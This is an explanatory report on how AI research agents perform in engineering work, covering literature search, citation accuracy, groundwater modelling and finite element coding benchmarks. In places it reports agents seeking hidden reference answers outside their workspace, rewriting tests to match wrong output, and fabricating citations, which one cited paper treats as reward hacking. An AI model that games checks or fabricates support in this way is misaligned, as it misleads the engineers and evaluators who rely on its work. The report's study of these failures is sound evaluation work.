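# AI agents in engineering research: where delegation fails and what human review is needed

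## What research agents do and what engineers answer for

An AI agent takes a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as web search, program code and files. Engineers and scientists now give agents work that junior staff used to do, such as searching the literature, analysing measurements, running simulations and drafting reports. Older engineering software ran calculations that an engineer had set up. An agent also does much of the setup, so it may make technical choices that are hard to see in the finished work, but the person who signs the work is still responsible for them.

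### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers typed questions using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), such a system is a generator, not an agent, if it has no loop.

An agent calls the same kind of model repeatedly. Suppose a user asks how far a plume of spilled solvent will travel underground. The model interprets the request and writes a plan. It requests a search, which the surrounding software runs before returning the results. The model takes values from the results, writes an input file, starts a simulation and reads the output. If the run crashes or the numbers look odd, it changes the file or the plan and tries again, until it judges the goal met or reaches a limit on time or money.

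The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and rules for when to stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and illustrates them with an agent that does research through a web browser. Under the example harness, the agent has instructions to prefer primary sources, can search and read freely, and must ask before submitting a form. The harness also checks that the cited pages support the final claims. Agents like this one, which search many sources and write a cited report, are called deep research agents.

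The harness can greatly affect an agent's performance. Gertler and colleagues report that the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on a set of 50 programming tasks. In *HydroMind*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent four open questions about modelling river flow, supplied only the data, and ran each question under three harnesses. The first was the general-purpose harness of OpenAI's Codex. The second added modelling tools that store the settings and predictions of every run. The third also made the agent write down a research design before running any model and record each later change to it. The team then recomputed every comparison the agent claimed to have made and read the code behind it. Under the first harness, 7 of 23 claims failed the check, compared with 4 of 20 under the second and 2 of 41 under the third.

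These numbers are small and come from a team testing its own system. Fang and colleagues also cite a study of agents' execution records in which the model explained far more of the behaviour than the harness did. Still, a report that an AI failed at an engineering task means little unless it names both the model and the harness.

The models inside agents are improving fast in late 2026, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation group METR. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of task the best models could complete, counted in human working time, doubled every four months, and that its new measurements show some abilities still growing exponentially. Models do worse where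 the work calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### A groundwater assessment, from search to signature

Much of what users delegate to agents is judgement. Passi and Singh call this "discretion" in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer on supervising agents. The user delegates both the task and the decision about which procedure to follow. An ordinary consulting assignment involves many such decisions.

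An engineer might have a client whose property has leaked solvent into the groundwater, with a drinking-water well 300 metres away. The client wants to know whether the solvent will reach the well, and the state regulator will want to see the reasoning. *Groundwater Contaminant Fate and Transport Modeling* (2016), guidance from Georgia's environmental regulator (EPD), sets out the steps of such a study and lists the choices a modeller has to defend.

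**Finding studies and standards.** A deep research agent can collect the published studies and the limits the site must meet. In doing so, it also decides which limits apply, which is a legal question. Georgia EPD names eight statutes that may govern a contaminated site, and the acceptable objectives of a model vary with the statute. Even a numerical limit can need interpreting. At one clean-up, the state standard for dioxins in surface water was 0.0797 picograms per litre, but EPA, the federal environmental agency, separately determined how to demonstrate compliance, using the minimum level of its approved laboratory method. An agent that reported only the state standard would have missed the figure that governs the sampling.

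**Cleaning and analysing the data.** Monitoring wells yield years of readings, some of which are missing, below the laboratory's detection limit, or strange-looking. Passi and Singh point out that a phrase like "cleaned the data" can hide decisions about which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the result could tolerate. They studied biologists, but the Georgia guidance addresses the same problem in groundwater modelling. It requires modellers to document and justify any exclusion of data, and its list of common errors includes leaving out the wells with the highest contamination. An agent told to remove outliers could easily make this error, since a well in the middle of a plume looks like an outlier. Illinois's rule on coal-ash ponds, in the text that Justia publishes, requires the owner to have a qualified professional engineer certify that the chosen statistical method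 suits the monitoring data.

**Running the model.** The modeller first forms a picture of how many water-bearing layers the site has, which way the water flows and where the solvent got in. Software turns this picture into equations. The modeller then sets conditions at the edges of the modelled area, a choice that Georgia EPD says can have "profound effects" on the outcome. To calibrate the model, the modeller adjusts uncertain inputs until the simulated values match the measured ones. Many combinations of inputs may match, and whoever runs the calibration chooses among them.

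A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on that choice. Solvent travels more slowly than the water carrying it, because some of it sticks to organic matter in the ground. The standard formula divides the water's speed by a retardation factor,

R = 1 + (ρ / n) × Koc × foc

where ρ is the bulk density of the soil, n its porosity, Koc the solvent's tendency to bind to organic carbon, and foc the fraction of the soil that is organic carbon. Let the water move 30 metres a year, with ρ at 1.7 kg/L, n at 0.3 and Koc at 100 L/kg. If organic carbon makes up 0.1% of the soil, R is about 1.6 and the solvent moves 19 metres a year. At 1%, R is about 6.7 and it moves 4.5 metres a year.

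Suppose a single survey finds the front of the plume 90 metres from the leak, and nobody knows when the leak began. Both values fit the survey, since the first implies a leak about five years ago and the second a leak 20 years ago. But with the first value, solvent reaches the drinking-water well in about 11 years, and with the second, in about 47. A real site would be more complicated, because this example leaves out chemical decay and the spreading of the plume. Still, Georgia EPD singles out the organic carbon fraction as an input to which these models are often sensitive, and it wants at least two rounds of sampling before anyone calibrates one.

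Modellers were automating calibration before AI agents existed. The same guidance warned in 2016 that automatic calibration can yield unreasonable values when the modeller supplies too few constraints. An agent may now choose the constraints as well. *AQUAH* (2025) describes an agent that turns a plain-language request into a river-basin simulation and a finished report, and advertises that the user needs "neither domain expertise nor coding". A user without domain expertise would struggle to notice a carbon fraction that is wrong by a factor of ten.

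**Writing the report.** Drafting requires judgment, even though it looks like the most clerical stage, because someone has to decide how strongly to state the conclusion. "The solvent should not reach the well for several decades" is a different finding from "between 11 and 47 years". Georgia EPD asks for predictions as ranges, and for enough detail that its own staff could duplicate the model. Firms have also started to automate part of the checking. The engineering company Jacobs has a tool that reviews draft contaminated-site reports for technical compliance. In a conference abstract published by ESAA (2025), Jacobs describes the tool as support for human reviewers.

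Where the law requires an engineer's seal, a licensed engineer must take responsibility for every choice behind the work, including any they never saw.

### Verification, validation and silent failure

Two checks could have caught a mistake in the plume calculation. Verification is checking that a computation correctly solves the equations or specification it was given. Here, an engineer would work out R by hand and confirm that the program's arrival time follows from its inputs. Validation is checking that those equations and inputs describe the real system well enough for the purpose. For the plume, an engineer could measure organic carbon in soil samples from the site or compare the model's prediction with a later round of readings. If the soil holds 0.1% organic carbon, the calculation would pass verification but fail validation, because the 47-year arrival time follows from inputs that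 don't match the site.

Practitioners use "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. Georgia EPD calls a test against field data held back from calibration "verification" and a comparison with an independent spreadsheet "validation", which is nearly the reverse of the usual meanings. When someone calls a model verified, it is worth asking how they tested it.

A silent failure is a run that finishes without an error message but gives a plausible, wrong result. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, illustrate this with a simulation of moving atoms, which advances in steps of a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Suppose the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent sets 1, the run wastes computing time but the physics is still correct. If it sets 10,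 the simulation crashes, so the error is obvious. If it sets 3, the simulation finishes but the thermodynamics are wrong. The output doesn't show this error, so someone has to read the script to find it.

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) gives an example closer to structural engineering. The code compiles, converges and produces smooth temperature fields, but its time steps violate a stability condition and the predicted stresses are off by a factor of three. A colleague's independent simulation reveals the error weeks later.

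People produced silent failures long before agents did. The Georgia list of common mistakes includes mixed units, a wrong sign on a pumping rate and typing errors in the inputs, and a model can still run with any of them. With an agent, however, the engineer reading the result may never have handled the inputs, and so would not remember a doubtful value to recheck.

### Responsible charge

United States licensing law requires engineers to have responsible charge of work that carries their seal, which means direct control and personal supervision of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement *Responsible Charge* takes this definition from the model law that state boards draw on, and adds that the engineer is engaged from conception to completion. Reviewing documents after others have prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not meet the definition.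 In the groundwater case, an engineer would be in responsible charge if they planned the soil sampling, questioned the carbon fraction and could order another run, but not if they only read the finished report, however carefully, before sealing it.

States word the duty differently. NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) explains that North Carolina licensees may not seal any engineering document for which they were not in responsible charge. The Alabama Administrative Code requires legal responsibility as well as control and supervision. The Florida Administrative Code assumes that people do the work, since it requires engineers to know first-hand how capable their "technical personnel" are and to judge those skills good enough for the job.

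The rules are strict because others build on engineering results without redoing them, and an error may stay hidden for years. In most offices, a reader queries a faulty memo and someone sends round a new version. An engineering result carries a named person's certification, and a contractor sites a treatment system or a town keeps a well open on the strength of it. Georgia EPD warns that small errors over the calibration period can grow greatly in a long forecast and come to light as later monitoring data arrive. A town relying on the 47-year figure could find solvent in its well in year 11. Auditors and doctors sign for their work too, so this is a difference of degree, but it does make relying on complaints to catch errors a poor plan.

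### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Controlled tests give agents tasks with known answers, usually many times. They yield failure rates, and can also identify causes if the experimenters change one thing at a time. However, they favour work that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check automatically, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up in the same way. That other work includes engineering tasks such as choosing the boundary of an aquifer model.

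A documented engineering case shows how an error arose in one job and what exposed it, but not how common the error is.

Trials of complete assignments are the closest to the work clients pay for, but they are also the hardest to grade because open questions have no answer key. Fang and colleagues could test whether their agent's claims agreed with its own data and code, but a claim can pass that test and still be wrong about the river. Other trials rely on expert graders, so their results depend partly on the graders' standards.

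Errors found in delivered reports show that real reviewers missed them. They are of little use for estimating failure rates, because nobody counts the sound reports. They also tend to be mistakes an outsider can spot, such as a citation to a nonexistent paper, which anyone can check with a search engine. A bad boundary condition is harder to find because it takes the input files and a modeller with time to check them.

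Studies of people who supervise agents show what those people check and what they let through, but the settings may differ a good deal from an engineering office. For example, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory whose staff went through the logs because they were evaluating the agents. An engineer with a deadline may not do that. Licensing rules and company procedures set out what people are supposed to do, but only the other evidence can show whether doing it catches errors.

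## Tests of literature search and citation

The groundwater job began with a search for studies and standards. A deep research agent can fail at this in three ways. It may cite a source that does not exist (a fabricated citation), cite a real source that does not say what the report cites it for (an unsupported citation), or miss relevant work. Readers cannot see from the report itself that work is missing. In tests from 2026, agents that search the web fabricated few sources, but unsupported citations and missed work were still common.

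### How an error enters a search

Suppose the engineer asks an agent how much organic carbon to expect in the soil under the site. The agent splits the request into sub-questions, such as which layers the solvent will pass through and what surveys have measured there. It writes search queries for each sub-question, opens some of the results and takes notes. It then merges the notes into a report and attaches citations.

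If the agent's plan leaves out the depth of the aquifer, the agent will look for the wrong soil in every later search. A query in geologists' vocabulary can miss studies by agronomists. The agent may also copy an organic carbon value for topsoil, which usually holds far more organic carbon than aquifer sediment. If it then records the value in its notes without the depth, the report can cite a real survey for a value ten times too high.

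Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors to the step where they began. They gave 20 research questions to three open-source systems in which several agents pass material to one another. A language model then judged whether sampled sentences from each step followed from the material that step received and kept the right citations. The table shows the share of sentences with a mistake in the two systems that ranked highest on a public leaderboard.

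| Step | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent (ModelScope) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying extracts from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% |
| Drafting chapters | no such step | 61.6% |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% |

AI-Q summarises all of a query's results together, while MS-Agent summarises one page at a time, which probably explains much of the gap between their summaries. The mistakes include missing citations as well as made-up content. The judging model matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 test sentences, so these figures are rough.

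An error can also persist when later steps work properly. In one case that Hirsch and colleagues traced, the search step fabricated a claim and the two later steps repeated it accurately. When the researchers gave AI-Q's final step the copied extracts instead of the notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information produced a similar gain. Both gains are only slightly larger than their standard errors.

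In January 2026, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited the full trail of plans, searches and summaries left by six agents, including those of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. They sorted the hallucinations into four types, whose initials spell PING:

- Propagation: a later step builds on an earlier false claim. This affected fewer than 2% of planned steps.
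- Intent: the plan misreads the request or drops part of it, as when a job search ignores the words "full-time". Agents neglected between 4% and 28% of the parts of a request.
- Noise-induced: the agent retrieves useful evidence and then underuses it. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible neglect, scores ran from 0.10 to 0.48.
- Grounding: the retrieved documents do not support a claim, or the claim cites the wrong one. This affected 22% to 32% of claims.

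These rates are high by design. Zhan and colleagues picked 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had hallucinated badly on them, and they altered the other 25 so that no correct answer existed. Google's agent rejected none of those 25. Salesforce's agent rejected 80%, but it also failed every answerable question of the same kind. An engineer who asks an agent for a measurement that nobody has made would likewise be asking a question with no correct answer.

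Errors rarely led to later errors. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of those that did arose in the first third of the run. An engineer who reads the plan and the first notes could catch some of these before the agent builds on them.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, December 2025) presents DEFT, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in finished reports. Five language models proposed categories based on about 1,000 reports, and human experts refined them. The largest category, at 19% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning professional-looking terms, methods or references with no factual basis. Gathering too little outside information came next at 16%, and failing to cross-check important or conflicting facts made up 9%. These are shares of the failures found, so they do not show how often a report fails. The team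 also found that thin searching and confident fabrication tended to occur together, which suggests that some agents fill gaps in the evidence with invented content.

### Fabricated citations

Models fabricate references far less often when they have documents to work from. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every bibliographic detail right in 31.8%. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models a set of papers to choose from, and references to anything outside the set averaged at most 1.2% for any model.

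Training is one possible cause of fabricated citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) starts from the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported, and a fabricated reference looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it.

Commercial products that search the web fall between the two extremes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested the links that such products cite. A link counted as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. A real page that no longer opens would therefore count as hallucinated if the archive never saved it.

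Their first test checked the links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. (The abstract gives 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.) Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were hallucinated, and between 5.4% and 18.5% failed to open, for whatever reason. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates of both and also gave the most links, at 113 per question. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 per question, of which 3.5% were hallucinated. Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinate links more often than simpler search tools, but the sample included only two such agents, and the finding depends on the result for Google's.

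A second test covered 168,021 links that three models gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. Of these links, 8.2% failed to open, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Architecture was among the fields with lower rates.

*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from transport engineering. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that cameras can count the passengers on a bus with high accuracy, and cited a ResearchGate page called "Vision-Based In-Vehicle Crowd Monitoring". The claim is plausible and the address looks normal, but the page does not exist.

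All of those systems date from 2025, and some newer ones do better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) found one failed link in 2,159 checks of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

AI tools still get details of real references wrong. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), also from November, tested Claude, Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Codex on a literature review of 102 articles. It found wrong titles attached to real articles, wrong page numbers, and a quotation from a referee's comment credited to an article.

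Even tools that rarely fabricate references produce some fabrications when many people use them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 17 fabricated references in that year's proceedings of a computing-education conference, up from three the year before. Consultants' reports have also contained fabricated references.

### Unsupported citations

The error in the other worked example in *ReportBench* is harder to spot. OpenAI's Deep Research credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a way of training models to write database queries and linked to a paper that does describe the method, but nobody named Kulkarni wrote that paper. Kulkarni had published on the same subject elsewhere, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model confused the two publications. The link works and the technical content is right, so a reader would notice the error only by comparing the names.

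Onweller and colleagues measured how often a cited page supports the claim it is cited for. They had 14 models answer research questions with web search, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it backed the specific facts. For the leading companies' models, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the claims passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest. GPT-5.4, whose links almost never failed, scored 48%.

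In tests by Onweller and colleagues, agents did worse on the fact check when they could make more tool calls, such as searches and page visits. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. They attribute the drop to models attaching facts to the wrong source more often when they combine many sources. They did not test this directly, but it fits the high error rates that Hirsch and colleagues found when an agent summarised several documents at once.

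The exact percentages depend on how the checker works. Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) shows that checking only the opening of a source inflates the apparent failure rate severalfold, because the support may come later. When checking whether sources were on topic, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters. If they applied the same limit when checking facts, some of the failures may be false alarms.

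More recent systems still have the problem. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) lists citation-quality scores of 67 for Claude's deep research product running Opus 5, 64 for ChatGPT's running GPT-5.6 Sol, and 33 for Gemini's running Gemini 3.7 Flash. A competing developer produced the report, and the scores are not directly comparable with Onweller and colleagues' percentages.

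*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) examined how models describe earlier work on a research question. Six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, received the same papers, and independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. The papers were real, but the models overstated how closely they matched. In engineering, a model making this error could report a test of a similar material as a test of the material in the design.

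### Relevant work missed

Missed literature is the hardest failure to measure, because someone has to decide what the agent should have found. *ReportBench* used the reference lists of published surveys as its standard. Those surveys averaged 153 references and OpenAI's reports averaged ten, so OpenAI's agent would have recovered less than 7% of the listed papers even if every paper it cited had been on the list. In July 2025, the OpenAI and Google agents each recovered 3% to 4%.

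Human reference lists are also a doubtful standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model rated only 51% of the papers that human authors cited as at least moderately relevant to their topic. Counting how many essential papers an agent includes is more informative. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, the benchmark marked 18 of the 102 articles as substantial. Codex cited 27 articles and covered 13 of those 18. Claude covered all 18 but cited 79, so the reader would still have to work out which ones mattered. The two human reviewers disagreed about which literature review was best.

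*ScholarCatalyst* (October 2026) tested whether agents could find the papers that had inspired new research. The first 100 results from the search tool contained 70% of the right papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. They also discarded many of the right papers in those results. A tool-calling agent kept 57% of them in its final ranking and a deep research agent kept 48%, or about 40% and 34% of all the right papers.

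*Autonomous Knowledge Agent From Query to Report Without Human Intervention* (Andreasen, Brochmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a literature agent that electrical engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology built around a small model running on a local computer. The agent wrote reports on three topics. For a question about microplastics in marine ecosystems, it identified 13 candidate papers but downloaded only one. The resulting report concentrated on a method of detecting microplastics and missed the main question. The three reports averaged 4.3 out of 5 for correctness but only 2 for scope. Three reports from a student prototype are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a report can represent its sources accurately and still be a poor review.

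Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that a report can cite every source correctly and still mislead if the search found an unrepresentative part of the evidence. Their method adjusts for this selection. On questions from medical reviews, switching between opposing document rankings changed the method's estimated answer 39% less than it changed the estimate from simply averaging the documents the agent had read.

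### Standards, paywalls and unpublished reports

These tests mostly use web questions and academic papers. Engineers also have to find the right edition of a standard, paywalled codes, and grey literature such as agency guidance and site reports, so the rates above may not apply to their searches.

A test on Thai law comes closest to the problem of superseded standards. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 models questions drawn from court decisions, together with the correct section of a statute. The section appeared either in its current wording or in the wording in force when the court decided the case. In a 2014 case, the law did not let a woman's sister inherit a social security payment. An amendment in 2015 added siblings, so a model reading the current text answered incorrectly. On a ten-point scale, giving models the current text instead of the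 older one lowered scores by an average of 0.45 where the rule had changed and by 0.79 on questions about repealed law. Scores did not fall where only the wording had changed.

Scoring the section numbers did not reveal errors in the version used, because a section's number stays the same when its text changes. The same problem can occur with engineering standards. A permit or building code may adopt a specific edition, so an agent that always retrieves the newest text may apply the wrong requirement. Checking a citation therefore includes checking that the edition matches the one the permit or contract requires.

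Paywalls make both searching and checking harder. In the larger of Rao and colleagues' tests, 7% to 17% of links, depending on the model, returned an "access refused" response, mostly from academic publishers. The researchers did not count these as failures. An agent that cites a paywalled standard may have seen only the catalogue entry or someone else's summary. The engineer needs a licensed copy to check the cited clause.

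Agents can easily miss grey literature because it may not be in the databases they search. At the dioxin clean-up described earlier, the figure that governed sampling came from a separate EPA determination about compliance. Good recall of journal articles would not show that an agent could find such a document.

### What each check can catch

A link checker catches fabricated citations whose links do not open. Rao and colleagues built one and let three models use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a browser, 11% were dead, which would add roughly one or two percentage points to the final rates. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano,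 used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

A link checker flags real pages that have moved or closed along with fabricated ones. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked. It also misses some fabricated references. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, a NotebookLM search returned a nonexistent article with the identifier of an unrelated paper. Comparing the title and authors at the link with those in the reference would expose the error.

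To find an unsupported citation, a reader has to locate the passage in the source and check that the value, units and conditions match the claim. For the solvent plume, that means confirming that the organic carbon figure comes from the right depth and kind of soil. A model can do some of this reading. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims about close matches and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Because the checks missed five wrong claims, an engineer should personally read the sources for any value that could change the design.

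A second search is needed to find missed work, because checking a report's citations cannot reveal papers it left out. Asking the same agent to search again may not be enough. In some of the failures that *ScholarCatalyst* traced, the follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed the remaining papers. A better second search starts somewhere else, such as the reference list of a key paper. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a system that repeatedly followed reference lists found about ten times as many of the expected papers as a plain database search. For standards and grey literature, the engineer can ask the regulator which documents and editions apply.

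## Tests of engineering computation and data analysis

In tests from 2026, the best agents wrote correct simulation code for most well-specified tasks. When agents submitted wrong code, they had checked it and missed the error. Fewer tests use measured data such as river flows and machine vibrations. These tests show that an agent may also learn how people collected the data instead of how the machine behaves.

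### A benchmark of finite element code

Engineers use the finite element method to calculate stress and movement in structures too complicated for a simple formula. To analyse a steel bracket, the program divides it into thousands of small blocks or triangles, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. Within each element, it assumes that movement varies between the nodes according to simple formulas called shape functions. This turns the physics into a large set of equations. For a bracket that springs back when the load comes off, they have the form

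K u = f

where f lists the forces on the nodes, u lists their unknown movements, and K describes how stiffly the elements connect them. The program solves for u and works out the stresses from it. If the metal yields or the load changes over time, the program repeats the calculation in small steps and carries the state of the material forward. A wrong derivative in a shape function can still produce a smooth and believable picture of the stress.

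*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 coding tasks in November, with five trials per task. Each task gave the model the inputs of a Python function and a detailed description of what the function had to compute. A program counted as correct only if its output matched a reference program's on every test input.

The models first wrote their code in one pass, without running it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, with 32.9%. Results varied widely by task. Fourteen of the 15 models succeeded every time at dividing a circle into triangles, but only 4 of 75 attempts gave correct shape functions for the Specht element, a triangle used for thin plates.

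Six of the models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code. SimpleAgent, the researchers' minimal harness for running Python and submitting an answer, raised the success rate of all six. OpenHands, a general-purpose harness with file editing, web access and planning tools, raised the rate for four models, left one unchanged and lowered Kimi K3's from 62.4% to 52.9%. Token and time limits were part of the trouble, since 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs hit one. But GPT-5.6 Luna fell from five successes to none on a structural dynamics task even though it finished every run.

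In preliminary runs, some agents looked for the reference programs outside their workspace. Hamdi and colleagues then isolated OpenHands from those files but left its internet access on, and some runs downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. The OpenHands scores may therefore be slightly too high.

### Right once in three attempts, or every time

The study reports two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is right, and Pass³ is the chance that all three are. For a task with n trials and c successes, the estimates are

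Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model succeeds in three of five trials, or 60% per attempt. There are ten ways to pick three of the five trials. Only two trials failed, so every group of three contains a success and Pass@3 is 100%. Just one group consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

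Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent scored 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³. The gap arises because Opus 5 was right in all five trials on 13 tasks, but in only one to three trials on each of the other four. An engineer with a new problem has no easy way of knowing whether Opus 5 will solve it reliably.

Pass@3 is the relevant measure for someone who can recognise the right answer among three candidates. The benchmark uses a reference program to do this, but an engineer who already had such a program would not need the agent. The 96.5% figure therefore overstates reliability for most delegated work. No model in either harness scored above 78.8% on Pass³. A higher Pass@3 also does not always come with a higher Pass³. SimpleAgent raised GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6%, while the model's Pass³ fell from 38.8% to 38.2%.

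### How wrong code passed the agents' own checks

Self-verification is an agent's checking of its own work. Across the two harnesses, agents submitted 926 programs as finished, and 249 (27%) were wrong. The agent had run some kind of check in all 249 cases.

Hamdi and colleagues sorted these failures into six categories, which they developed by reading more than 20 of the records. They then had three language models classify all 249, and a fourth model settled the 145 cases in which the three disagreed. Many cases fell into more than one category.

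| Weakness in the checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix, among other general properties, as confirmation that its solver was right |
| Test and code shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to work out the expected results |
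| Agent adjusted the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests passed, and the new version gave an impossible negative value |
| Tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

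The top two weaknesses occurred together in 55% of cases. The agent typically tried one or two easy shapes and checked for properties that any correct solver would have. These checks are worth running because a solver that fails them is certainly wrong, but many incorrect solvers also pass them.

An error is harder to catch when the code and its tests share it. If an agent misunderstands a material parameter, it can write a hundred tests based on the same misunderstanding, and all of them will pass. To catch the mistake, someone has to get the expected value from another source, such as a published solution or a hand calculation by a person who has read the specification independently.

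Changing code after testing is the easiest weakness to fix. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which required the agent's latest run to finish without an error but did not require the agent to submit the code it had just run. A harness could enforce this second requirement automatically. When an agent adjusts a test, the final test file does not show the change, so a reviewer would have to look at earlier versions.

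The percentages describe only failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the checks behind the 677 correct submissions, and those checks may have been just as weak. The categories therefore show what the checks missed, but not how much the success rate would have risen with better checking.

### Splitting the work between a coder and a tester

The models that wrote the best code did not write the best tests. In a separate part of the study, each model wrote tests from the task description. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty versions that the researchers had prepared. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6%. Fable 5.1, the best coder, reached only 49.9%. It solved two versions of a plate-bending task in all five trials, but none of the tests it wrote for that task succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher on tests (74.3%) than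 on code (54.1%).

Hamdi and colleagues then paired two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder wrote the program. The tester received the task description and a compiled copy of the program, so it could run the program but not read its source code. It wrote its own tests, reused them on each new version and sent the coder written feedback. Only the tester could approve the final submission. With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the pair scored 97.6% on Pass@3 and 88.8% on Pass³, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 91.8% and 84.7%.

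In one run on a rubber-like material, Fable's first program reproduced an exact solution for a uniform stretch almost perfectly. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed 7 of its 15 tests. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra added a test that shifted the whole boundary sideways by the same distance. The inside of the material should have moved with the boundary, but it did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in a shape function. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the benchmark's own evaluation.

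The researchers never ran Fable or Astra alone in a harness, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from splitting the roles. They compared the pair only with the same models writing code in one pass, and some of the improvement must come from being able to run the code. They call the experiment exploratory and recommend a comparison with single agents on the same computing budget.

The testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. Fifteen of these came from two tasks: the Specht shape functions, and the version of the plate-bending task in which the coder had to write those functions itself. When the researchers supplied the shape functions, both pairs solved the plate task every time. When Fable coded and Astra tested, all five attempts at the harder version were wrong, and Astra approved them all. Adding a second agent helped a great deal overall, but it helped little with the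 shape functions, the one component that was hard for nearly every model.

### An agent on astrophysics problems

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested an agent called CMBAgent on 18 astrophysics tasks. Fourteen of them required CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The researchers ran each task ten times and scored both the settings and the resulting curve on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent averaged 0.85 with access to CAMB's documentation and 0.15 without it. The underlying model scored about zero without the agent software.

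That model was GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The types of failure are more informative. The bare model's code mostly did not run. The agent without documentation had better tools and got more code to run, but in about 47% of its trials it chose acceptable settings and then computed the wrong numbers, which is harder to notice than code that does not run.

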